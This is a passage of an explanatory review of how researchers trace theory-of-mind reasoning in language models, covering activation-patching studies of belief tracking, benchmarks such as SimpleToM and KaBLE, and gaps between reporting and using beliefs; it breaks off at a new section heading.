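Steering can improve a model's answers without showing how the model arrives at them. To trace the steps, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. Most of their findings concern questions the models answer correctly.

### Swapping one colour

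A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue". In another run, the text has "red" instead, and the model answers "red". In an interchange intervention, the researcher repeats the "blue" run but, at the moment of answering, replaces one slice of the model's activations with the same slice from the "red" run. If the model now answers "red" even though the text still has "blue", the slice carried the colour.

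The example comes from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a preprint that Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han released in July 2026. A slice is the part of a vector that lies along a few chosen directions. If P picks out that part, the new vector is

x_new = P x_red + (x_blue − P x_blue).

Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the "blue" run and (−3, 4, 7) in the "red" run, and the slice was the first number. Copying the slice from the "red" run into the "blue" run would give (−3, 5, 1). Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and researchers usually find the slice by training. They keep the model fixed, adjust P until copying the slice changes the answers as predicted, and then test P on other items.

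A trained slice can pass such a test even if the model doesn't normally use it, so comparisons with random slices matter. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats two further warnings from work on the method. Results depend on which texts the researcher pairs and how they measure the effect. A successful copy shows that a part contributes in one set-up, but not how the whole computation works.

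### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues gave the most detailed account so far of how a model works out what a character believes, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025; ICLR 2026). They wrote simple stories with two characters, two containers and two contents. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds. If the story gives that character no way of knowing, the right answer is "unknown".

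They tested 15 models and chose the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The interventions used 80 pairs of stories, and the model answered the questions about all of them correctly.

The main experiments concern knowledge and ignorance, not false beliefs, because no character in these stories is mistaken. Bob is right about the bottle and either right or ignorant about the cup. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action.

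### How the model finds the coffee

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model goes through these steps to answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

1. **Labelling by order.** As it reads the story, the model marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second. It does the same for the two containers and the two drinks.
2. **Tying the three together.** At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels "second character" and "second object" beside the label "second drink".
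3. **Labelling the question.** The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question bring "second character" and "second object" to the last position, the colon after "Answer".
4. **Finding the right drink.** The model looks back from the colon for a position with matching labels. It finds the one at "coffee" and fetches the label "second drink".
5. **Fetching the word.** It looks back again, this time for the position labelled "second drink", and fetches "coffee" itself.

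Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. Attention heads carry them out. A head computes a vector q from the position that looks back and a vector k from each earlier position, and gives each earlier position a weight proportional to

e^(q · k / √d),

where d is the length of the two vectors. The weight is large when q and k point in similar directions, as they do when the labels match. The head then brings over information from the positions with the largest weights.

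The best evidence for this account comes from copying a vector between the model's runs on two stories. In the original story, Carla comes second and the answer is "coffee". In the donor story, she comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the whole vector at the final colon from the donor run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which it would not answer in either run by itself.

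Beer appears only in the original story, where it belongs to Bob. The copied vector must therefore have carried something like "first drink" rather than the name of a drink. "First drink" refers to tea in the donor story and beer in the original.

Researchers used other copies to locate the earlier steps. They measured how often the model gave the answer that the hypothesised steps predict.

| Vectors copied from the donor run | Layers where the predicted answer appeared | What they seem to carry |
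|---|---|---|
| At the characters and containers in the story, with those at the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | The order labels of characters and containers |
| At the two drinks, from the same story told in reverse order | 33–38 | The labels tied to each drink |
| At the final colon | 34–52 | The order label of the right drink |
| At the final colon | After 56 | The drink itself |

As a check on the experiment in the top row, the researchers let the vectors at the drinks change too, and the copy no longer had much effect. The account predicts this, because the labels at the drinks and in the question then change together and still match.

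The other two models gave similar results. But none of these five steps is specific to belief. A model would need much the same steps to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", so the evidence so far is about keeping track of who did what.

### When Bob can see Carla

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee, although he did not fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model forms another label at the sentence about who sees whom. While reading the question, the model uses this label to look back at that sentence and retrieve information about Carla, which lets it answer a question about Bob with the drink linked to her.

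To test this, the researchers took stories in which one character could not see the other, so the answer was "unknown", and copied in vectors from stories in which the character could.

- Copying only the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer to the drink between layers 10 and 23.
- Copying only the question and answer positions worked after layer 31.
- Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards.

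Between layers 24 and 31, neither copy worked alone. The researchers attribute this to the label existing by then both at the sentence and in the question, so that replacing only one leaves a mismatch. This explains the gap well, but they are less sure what the model fetches. Accuracy fell when they blocked the sentence from receiving information from earlier in the story. That fits the idea that the sentence passes on Carla's order label, though they call this speculation.

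The stories in these experiments state outright who can see whom, so they don't test whether a model understands that someone busy with something else can miss a swap in front of her, as Noor's story requires. When the stories had three characters, none of the three models could reliably handle sentences about who sees whom, so the researchers could test only the other steps, which they did in Qwen.

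They did run a smaller check on BigToM, using Noor's story. In their version, the right answer was "almond milk", the second milk in the story. The donor was an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", came first. Copying the donor's vector at the last position between layers 33 and 51 made Llama-3-70B answer "oat milk", the first milk in Noor's story. Copying it after layer 59 made the model answer "thrilling plot". Exchanging activations between true-belief and false-belief stories also switched the answers, in a pattern of layers like the one for Bob and Carla.

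The steps seem to carry over to real false-belief items, although Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. But a slice found with Bob and Carla can't simply be reused to examine Noor, because the order label of the right answer lay along quite different directions in the two sets of stories.

### A slot and a router

Prakash and colleagues explain how a model finds the content of a belief, but say less about how it keeps that content apart from reality. Steele, Wen and Han tested this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks, a sentence about what is actually true, or just "The cup is". They used open models from three families, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The base models needed four worked examples to answer both kinds of question well.

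They found two separate mechanisms. One, which they call the value slot, stores the colour. A slice they trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 89 to 95% of the effect it had on belief. In OLMo 2, the transfer from reality to belief was 85%. The slot therefore seems to hold "blue" without any mark that this is only Anna's belief.

In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on the activations at the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The slice of the activations that controlled the answer did not carry this information, though the probe result alone would have suggested that it did.

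The other mechanism, the router, works at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reads out. To find it, the researchers copied a slice from a text about a different object and colour, such as one saying that somebody believes a hat is green. The model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red", the real colour. With the copied slice, the answer became "blue", Anna's belief, in every case. If the slice had carried a colour, the answer would have become "green". A slice from a text about reality had the opposite effect, making the model answer questions about Anna's belief with the real colour.

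The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since each had at most 28% of its usual effect when the researchers used it in place of the other. The models also rely on them in normal runs. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and its answers moved towards the real colour. Removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random slices made almost no difference.

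### Two ways to fill the slot

A text can state a character's belief, as it does for Anna, or leave the model to derive it. For example, if Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it, the model has to derive that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Steele, Wen and Han trained one slice on stated beliefs and another on derived ones. In the base models, each slice kept 74 to 97% of its effect when they used it on the other kind of belief, so both kinds seem to end up largely in the same slot. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the slice trained on stated beliefs kept only 47% of its effect when used on derived ones, while the slice trained on derived beliefs kept 89% when used on stated ones.

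They then changed the text so that Carol saw the other painter. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the derived beliefs changed to the colour Carol now saw, and the figures for the 14-billion-parameter model and Mistral-7B were almost the same. Adding a sentence about what someone saw left at least 95% of the stated beliefs unchanged.

Derived beliefs therefore depend on what the text says the character saw. But this experiment changed the text, not the activations, so it doesn't show which part of the network makes the inference. The researchers point this out and rely on the lookbacks of Prakash and colleagues for that. In such regular texts, a model could also succeed by finding the name after "sees" and giving that person's colour.

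### From 3 to 7 billion parameters

Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed the questions about Carol, while three with about 7 billion answered them well whichever painter came first. The smallest Pythia model tested was half as accurate when the painter whom Carol had seen acted first, which suggests that it was repeating the last colour. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. Qwen was the only family tested at both sizes, so differences between families may explain part of the improvement.

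Elicitation explains another part. With four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B also reached 87%, and its answers no longer depended on the order. But when belief and reality conflicted, the examples did not help it keep them apart. It learned to rely on the order of the sentences instead, and its answers about beliefs got worse. Steele, Wen and Han conclude that the model can derive a belief from what a character saw but cannot keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality.

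Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), makes the second half of that conclusion less certain. It tested three models of about this size, including Qwen2.5-3B, on texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a memory or somebody's belief. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the colour in the painting with 94%, and did about as well on the other contexts. Both colours were apparently still available, so the model's trouble with conflicts may lie in selecting between them. However, the prompts differed, and a model can easily retain a colour that is stated in the text.

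The companion paper also suggests that the router isn't specific to minds. Slices trained on one context, such as a hypothetical one, also largely controlled the others, including belief. The transfer was between 71% and 89% in the three models, where 0% is the effect of a random slice and 100% is full control.

Steele and colleagues added a vector of average differences, much like the one Bortoletto and colleagues used for steering, and it changed the answer in 48% of cases. But each of 20 random vectors also changed the answer, in between 16% and 58% of cases. Intervening on a trained four-dimensional subspace changed it every time. Bortoletto and colleagues did not compare their steering vector with random ones, and this result makes that omission more of a concern, although the models and tasks are different.

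The other result separates what a model reports from what it reasons with. The prompt gave a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one slice always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. Changing another always changed the recipient, and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the slice for the colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

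Both papers are recent preprints by the same three researchers. The researchers list the small set of templates as a limitation. The answer is also always a single word, nearly always a colour. They did not test whether the router affects what the model expects a character to do. In the Qwen models, inserting a belief router into a question that already asked about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer, probably because the copied activations did not quite fit the new text.

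### Sparse parameters and "belief heads"

Other researchers look for the parts of a network that belief tasks depend on, without spelling out the steps. Steele, Wen and Han report that Wu and colleagues (2025) identified sparse patterns of parameters whose disturbance makes models worse at theory-of-mind tasks. This shows that the models need those parameters for the tasks, but not what the parameters do. Disturbing parameters that help a model keep track of who is who in a story could also make it worse at these tasks.

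Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report "belief heads", attention heads that matter for questions about belief. An AI research system, also called Mechanist, planned and ran much of the work. The test items describe a false belief held by James, for example that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then completes a sentence about either where James thinks the final is or where it really is (New Jersey).

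In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34%. Accuracy on the reality questions was still 71%, and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. Switching off three heads in later layers lowered accuracy on the reality questions from 78% to 21% and raised it on the belief questions to 100%. Switching off random heads had little effect. OLMo and Qwen2.5 models have similar heads.

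The name "belief head" may overstate what the head does. The text mentions only Los Angeles, so a model can answer the belief question by copying. To answer the reality question, it has to recall New Jersey from training instead of copying Los Angeles. With the three later heads switched off, Pythia-1B behaved almost as if it always copied. The head in layer 4 may therefore copy from the text whether or not anybody believes what it copies. Noor's story would be a better test, because it mentions both kinds of milk.

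### Unselected or never derived

With these mechanisms, we can say more precisely what can go wrong. Suppose Noor misses the swap and the model answers "almond milk".

| Fault | Was her belief derived? | Copy that should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The router selects reality | Yes, but the model did not select it | The belief router from an unrelated text |
| The model selects the label for the first milk but fails to fetch the word | Yes, but it did not reach the answer | The late vector at the last position, from a run with the right answer |
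| The model ties the oat milk to the coworker | No, or for the wrong person | The vectors at the two milks |
| The model registers that Noor missed the swap, but this does not reach the question | No, although the facts were available | The vectors at the question, from a run in which they did reach it |
| The model does not register that she missed the swap | No | The vectors at the sentence about what she noticed, together with those at the question |

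The distinction between a belief the model fails to select and one it never derived is less sharp than the table suggests. In the account by Prakash and colleagues, the model combines who saw what with who did what while it reads the question. Before that, unless the text states Noor's belief, the activations may hold only the facts from which it follows, and not the belief itself. A stated belief can already be in the activations without being selected.

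The top row of the table offers the clearest test. A researcher would take a story that the model gets wrong and insert the belief router from a text about something else, such as the hat. If the answer changes to "oat milk", the words can't have come from the donor text, so the model had them available for Noor. In the conflict texts that Steele, Wen and Han used to find the router, Anna's belief always differed from reality, so the router might only make the model give the other colour. The test therefore needs a control in which Noor saw the swap, where inserting the router should leave the answer at "almond milk".

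Scores alone are weaker evidence. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 87% of the questions about characters like Bob and Carla when the text had no sentences about who sees whom, but 43% when it included them. The instruction-tuned version still answered 91% correctly with those sentences included. The base model could evidently link drinks to people and use the required format, so it probably failed to use what one character saw of the other.

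A model's answers about paintings could also help locate the problem. If the same router handles both paintings and beliefs, a model that can tell a painted cup from the real one but gets Noor's belief wrong is more likely to have trouble deriving that belief than selecting it.

### Items that models get wrong

Neither Prakash and colleagues nor Steele, Wen and Han traced the cause of a model's own errors on false-belief stories. Prakash and colleagues left out every item the model got wrong, and Steele, Wen and Han used texts on which the models already answered at least 82% of the belief questions correctly. Researchers produced the error in the top row of the table by removing the belief router, but a model that fails without this interference may have a faulty router, or may never have used these steps on that story.

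Wang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise from a model's activations whether a question was about belief or reality, then strengthened the attention heads that matched the question type. On new items, the net share of answers that improved was 15.3% for Pythia-410M, 8.8% for Pythia-1B and 3.5% for Pythia-2.8B. Only about 1% of the answers that had been right became wrong. In one item, the speaker falsely believes that hydrogen has atomic number 3. When asked what the speaker thinks, the model answered 1 before the head was strengthened and 3 afterwards.

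Here the answer was in the text and the model failed to give it, which fits a failure of selection. The intervention supplied that selection by using a probe to choose which kind of answer to favour. But the text stated all the beliefs, so these corrections don't show whether a model had derived a belief from what somebody saw. The gain was also largest in Pythia-410M, the one model in which the researchers could not clearly locate any belief heads. They compared the method with a hint in the prompt, but not with strengthening random heads. Earlier steering experiments corrected wrong answers about derived beliefs, but did not establish which step had failed.

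Much stronger models also made errors on stated beliefs in this study. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 answered 49% of the belief questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%, although all three were almost perfect on the reality questions. Because the beliefs were stated, the models didn't have to derive them, so the errors must come from selecting the stated belief or from how the models understood the question. Interchange interventions could help distinguish these two causes, but they require access to the models' activations.

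## Do models use the beliefs they can report?

A model can correctly report what somebody believes and then fail to use that belief when predicting the person's behaviour. The report and the prediction are both answers, so researchers can look for this gap in closed models whose activations they cannot see.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models generate 3,600 very short stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow the story.

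- **Mental state.** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement.** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories don't use words like "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer that nobody can see inside a closed can. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
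|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Most of these models are now old, but the newest that Gu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 from August 2025, shows the same gap. Reasoning models generally judged better than the others, but newer ones did not always do better than older ones. For example, o1-preview predicted behaviour better than both GPT-5 and its own successor, o1, which scored 58.8%.

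Guessing on a question with two answers would score about 50%, so a model that scores 10% is consistently answering that Mary's purchase was unreasonable. It does this either because it treats her as if she knew about the mould or because it takes "reasonable" to mean that things turned out well. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three large models, and none of the models scored above 30%. People who answered 150 of the questions did about equally well on all three types, so odd wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

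The mental-state scores are less impressive than they look because the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" gets 100%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored only 62.1%, and the smaller model's higher score looks more like a preference for "no" than better understanding. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a model could answer one correctly by reasoning about reality alone. Although that is true of a single story, adding a matched version in which Mary opens the can first would show whether the "no" depends on what she could see.

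### What a reminder changes

Gu and colleagues also tried several aids with three of the models. In one, they included the mental-state question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt as a reminder. In another, they told the model to think carefully about what each person is aware of.

| Model and question | No aid | "Think step by step" | Think about awareness | Reminder | Reminder and awareness |
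|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 87.4% | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 86.7% | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 92.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 77.8% | 84.1% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 79.9% | 25.8% | 90.7% |

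All the information about Mary in the reminder came from the model itself, so the reminder's effect on the behaviour questions is good evidence that the models could have answered them without learning anything new. But the reminder also shows the model that awareness matters, and the behaviour question partly tests whether the model notices this unprompted.

In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would care most about safety and would call animal control. It did not consider whether the neighbour knew about the snake. The general instruction gave the model room to reason but did not direct it to that question.

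The judgement questions are harder to explain this way. Even when the prompt included Llama-3.1-405B's own statement that Mary was unaware, the model called her purchase unreasonable about three times out of four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once argued that an action could be unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue". A model that reasons like this has the right information about the character but applies a different standard of reasonableness.

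### Choosing whom to help

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, asked models to choose an action of their own, rather than asking about a character's next action, as in the question about Mary. They adapted about 500 stories from ToMi. In one, Owen believes that a suit is in the cupboard, but Nathan has moved it to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model has to say whom it would most like to help by telling him where the suit is. The correct answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows.

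In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 answered 93% of the ordinary ToMi questions correctly but chose the right person only 50% of the time. Google's PaLM 2, in its larger version, scored 87% and 30%. The new task has more options, so guessing gives 26% instead of 50%. One way to allow for this is to divide a model's lead over guessing by the largest possible lead:

ordinary question: (93 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 86%

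whom to help: (50 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 32%.

The extra options therefore don't fully explain GPT-4's drop. The task was also clear to people, since at least 17 of 20 raters agreed on each of about 80 items.

Zhou and colleagues then added hints. Stating that Owen would look in the cupboard helped a great deal, but it also supplied the belief. Saying only that the useful information was about an item's location also helped, especially for PaLM 2, although this reveals nothing about what either man believes. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out which facts are relevant to the question.

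The size of the gap also depends on how one measures the model's ability to report beliefs. Without aids, GPT-4 scored below the 93% on ToMi's false-belief questions in tests by Wilf and colleagues and by Sclar and colleagues. If a favourable prompt partly explains the 93%, GPT-4 grasped the beliefs less securely than the comparison implies.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind, because researchers assume that anyone who can predict a partner's behaviour will act on the prediction.

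They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how well a player adapted by its regret per round, the average number of points it lost compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ).

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the player's score in round t, and r*ₜ is the score of the best possible player. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and scores 1. A player that chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1. The last column of the table gives the regret a model would have had if it had chosen the best reply to its own predictions.

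| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B, instruction-tuned | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B predicted nearly every move but played little better than a random player. The small reasoning model played almost perfectly but often gave the wrong answer when asked what its partner would do. A researcher who asked it only for predictions would have underestimated it.

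These games are weaker evidence about beliefs than the terms suggest. After 50 rounds of rock, a model can predict "rock" by continuing the pattern. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when it had to answer a question about the next move instead of continuing the record of the game, which fits this explanation. The partner also has no beliefs that the model needs to infer.

Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to do, but its regret was still 0.24 per round, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habit from scratch. So a failure to retrieve the prediction doesn't fully explain the model's poor play. Some of the trouble was in choosing a reply, perhaps because the record of the game was so long.

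Llama-2 and Mixtral are now far behind the best models, and GPT-5 did about as well as people in the repeated game that Sohail and colleagues used. But reasoning models don't always adapt to their partners. In rock, paper, scissors, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.91 when its partner's moves depended on the model's previous move.

### Does GPT-4o have one theory of mind?

If Jason likes apples and thinks the box holds oranges, a person who knows this can predict what he will do. She can use the same understanding of how people act to infer what he thinks from what he does. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers fit together in this way. They required the answers to be coherent (to combine beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way), abstract (to carry over to other situations) and consistent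 (to agree whether the model reasons from mental states to actions or the other way round). GPT-4o did not have to reason like a person to pass the last two tests.

In the first set of items, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has a belief about what each holds. He likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers used all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, asked which container he would open, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "box" and "basket". A sensible person opens the box unless he believes it holds only a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes.

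GPT-4o's answers matched this rule better than they matched simpler ones that ignored Jason's beliefs, his desires or the walk. GPT-4o was right in more than 85% of cases, the score it would have got by always answering "box".

The second set has the same logical structure. Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket, so a model with one general theory should give matching answers across the two sets. GPT-4o's answers again agreed best with the full rule, though less closely than in the first set. But its predictions for the two sets correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

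A researcher who used either set alone could have reported that GPT-4o reasons about actions much as people do. Muchovej and colleagues found the difference only by comparing the two sets. Success on standard false-belief items can mislead in the same way, because the items all require much the same inference in much the same setting.

The third test compared predictions with inferences. If a model has a single theory, Bayes' rule links the two:

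P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m),

where m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n stands for the other mental states. Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient check that doesn't assume the model follows Bayes' rule. Suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket, and the model infers that he believes there are apples in the box. The researchers put that belief back into the prediction task. If the model now predicts that Jason will open the box, its inference doesn't explain the action it was supposed to explain. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both settings.

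Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences, a stronger claim than that it falls short of a perfect score. Some of the low correlations may have other causes. If Jason believes the box holds both fruits and opens it, we can't tell from his action which one he likes, so the model's answer may vary for no good reason. Waiting 85 minutes for a film is also a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps, and people might not treat the two alike. The researchers tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and compared it with rules meant to capture human reasoning rather than with people's own answers.

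### What the user believes

A chatbot also has to keep track of what the person it is talking to believes. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a test set of 13 tasks about facts, knowledge and belief, which they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models answered yes less often when X was false.

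Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "believe", and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims, so the models confirmed a doubt more often when the doubted claim was false.

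These differences seem to arise because the models check the fact instead of answering the question. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Nguyen and Salim then told the models either to check the facts or not to. These are the results for false claims.

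| The user's words | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

They also reduced the attention that the models gave to the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted 2 from the attention scores for the claim's words, which cut the weight of those words relative to the others to about 14% of its original value. Accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while the model's accuracy at saying whether those claims were true fell only slightly, from 83% to 80%. The change had little or no clear effect in the other nine models.

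### A habit of correcting, or no record of the belief?

The prompt states the user's belief, so a model could confirm it by copying, without inferring anything. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model can't represent false beliefs. The effect of a single instruction suggests that the errors come from a habit of checking facts. Some may also come from the answer options, which were "yes", "no" and "undeterminable", because none of them allows a helpful reply to a mistaken user, such as "Yes, you believe that, but it is false".

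But "yes" is the right answer to every item, including those with "seriously doubt", so the instruction not to check facts might only make models say "yes" more often. Nguyen and Salim varied the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first letter but not for the word "yes". They suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", where the right answer is "no".

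The problem extends beyond the user's beliefs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often failed to report the false beliefs that the text attributed to James. These beliefs contradicted facts the model had learned in training, whereas training gives a model no information about what is in Noor's pitcher. The small base model Pythia-1B did much better on beliefs that contradicted known facts. The comparison is loose because the two models' tests had different formats, but the difference is what one would expect if developers had trained later models to correct errors.

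A better comparison would use the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. If instruction tuning makes models fail to acknowledge users' false beliefs, the base version should acknowledge them more often. Researchers could also test whether a model uses a belief that it fails to acknowledge. Suppose a user says she believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model denies that she believes this. If it still predicts that she will book a flight to Los Angeles, it has represented her belief, and its denial comes from how the question was asked.

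### Knowledge not applied, or a narrow skill?

The gap between reporting a belief and applying it has two main explanations. The model may know what Mary is unaware of but not use this when predicting what she will do. Or it may have learned to answer one form of question, such as "Is she aware?", without learning anything that would also help it predict her actions.

Models did much better on the behaviour questions when the reminders showed them their own earlier answer, which favours the first explanation. The comparison of the two settings favours the second, at least for GPT-4o. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) also supports the second. Models in that study wrote out the beliefs of every character in 895 stories from *ToMBench*. The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that combines how many of the expected beliefs it found with how many of its own were correct. Models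 had particular trouble working out who had access to which information. But writing a full list is demanding in itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists after the researchers had checked its work against only 21 stories annotated by people.

The two explanations imply different patterns of errors. If a model bases its prediction on what it takes Mary to know, then on the few stories where it wrongly says she is aware of the mould, it should also predict that she will report it. If it uses separate skills to judge what she knows and predict what she will do, its errors on the two questions should be mostly unrelated. The large models make too few errors on SimpleToM's mental-state question for this test to work well, so it would need a harder set of stories.

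Experiments on activations suggest that models may only partly use the beliefs they can report. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral with vectors taken from belief questions, its answers about actions improved slightly, so the two kinds of question seem to share something in the model's activations. But in Qwen2.5-3B, Steele and colleagues could change the colour the model reported without changing the conclusion it drew from that colour. A model may hold the same information in two places and report from one while reasoning from the other. To test this for Mary, a researcher could change the activations that make the model say she is unaware of the mould, and check whether its prediction of what she will do also changes.

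## Does the distinction between competence and performance apply to language models?

The claim that a model knows Mary is unaware of the mould but doesn't use this knowledge relies on the distinction between competence and performance. Linguists drew this distinction for people, and psychologists have debated for decades whether young children understand beliefs better than their answers suggest. That debate is a useful guide to the one about language models, partly because some of its most striking evidence proved unreliable.

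### From grammar to children

"The barista the manager the owner hired trained quit" is a grammatical English sentence. The barista quit, the manager had trained her, and the owner had hired the manager. Most speakers struggle to follow it, though they have no trouble with "The barista the manager trained quit". In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky argued that a theory of grammar should describe what speakers know about their language and leave out the effects of limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue.

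There are good reasons to say that speakers know the rule behind the longer sentence. They use it in the shorter one, and they can work out the longer one with time and a pencil. Limited memory also explains why each added layer makes such sentences harder.

Three-year-olds usually fail the false-belief task by pointing to where the object really is. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes two explanations. Empiricists hold that children acquire the concept of belief at around four. Nativists hold that younger children already have the concept but cannot yet control their attention and responses well enough to pass.

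Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argued that the task is a poor test of theory of mind whichever reading is right. Passing it requires other abilities, and a child can have a theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs. For example, if a toddler hands Noor the oat milk because Noor wants it, the toddler has understood something about Noor's mind, even if he or she would fail the test.

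### Practice with two pictures

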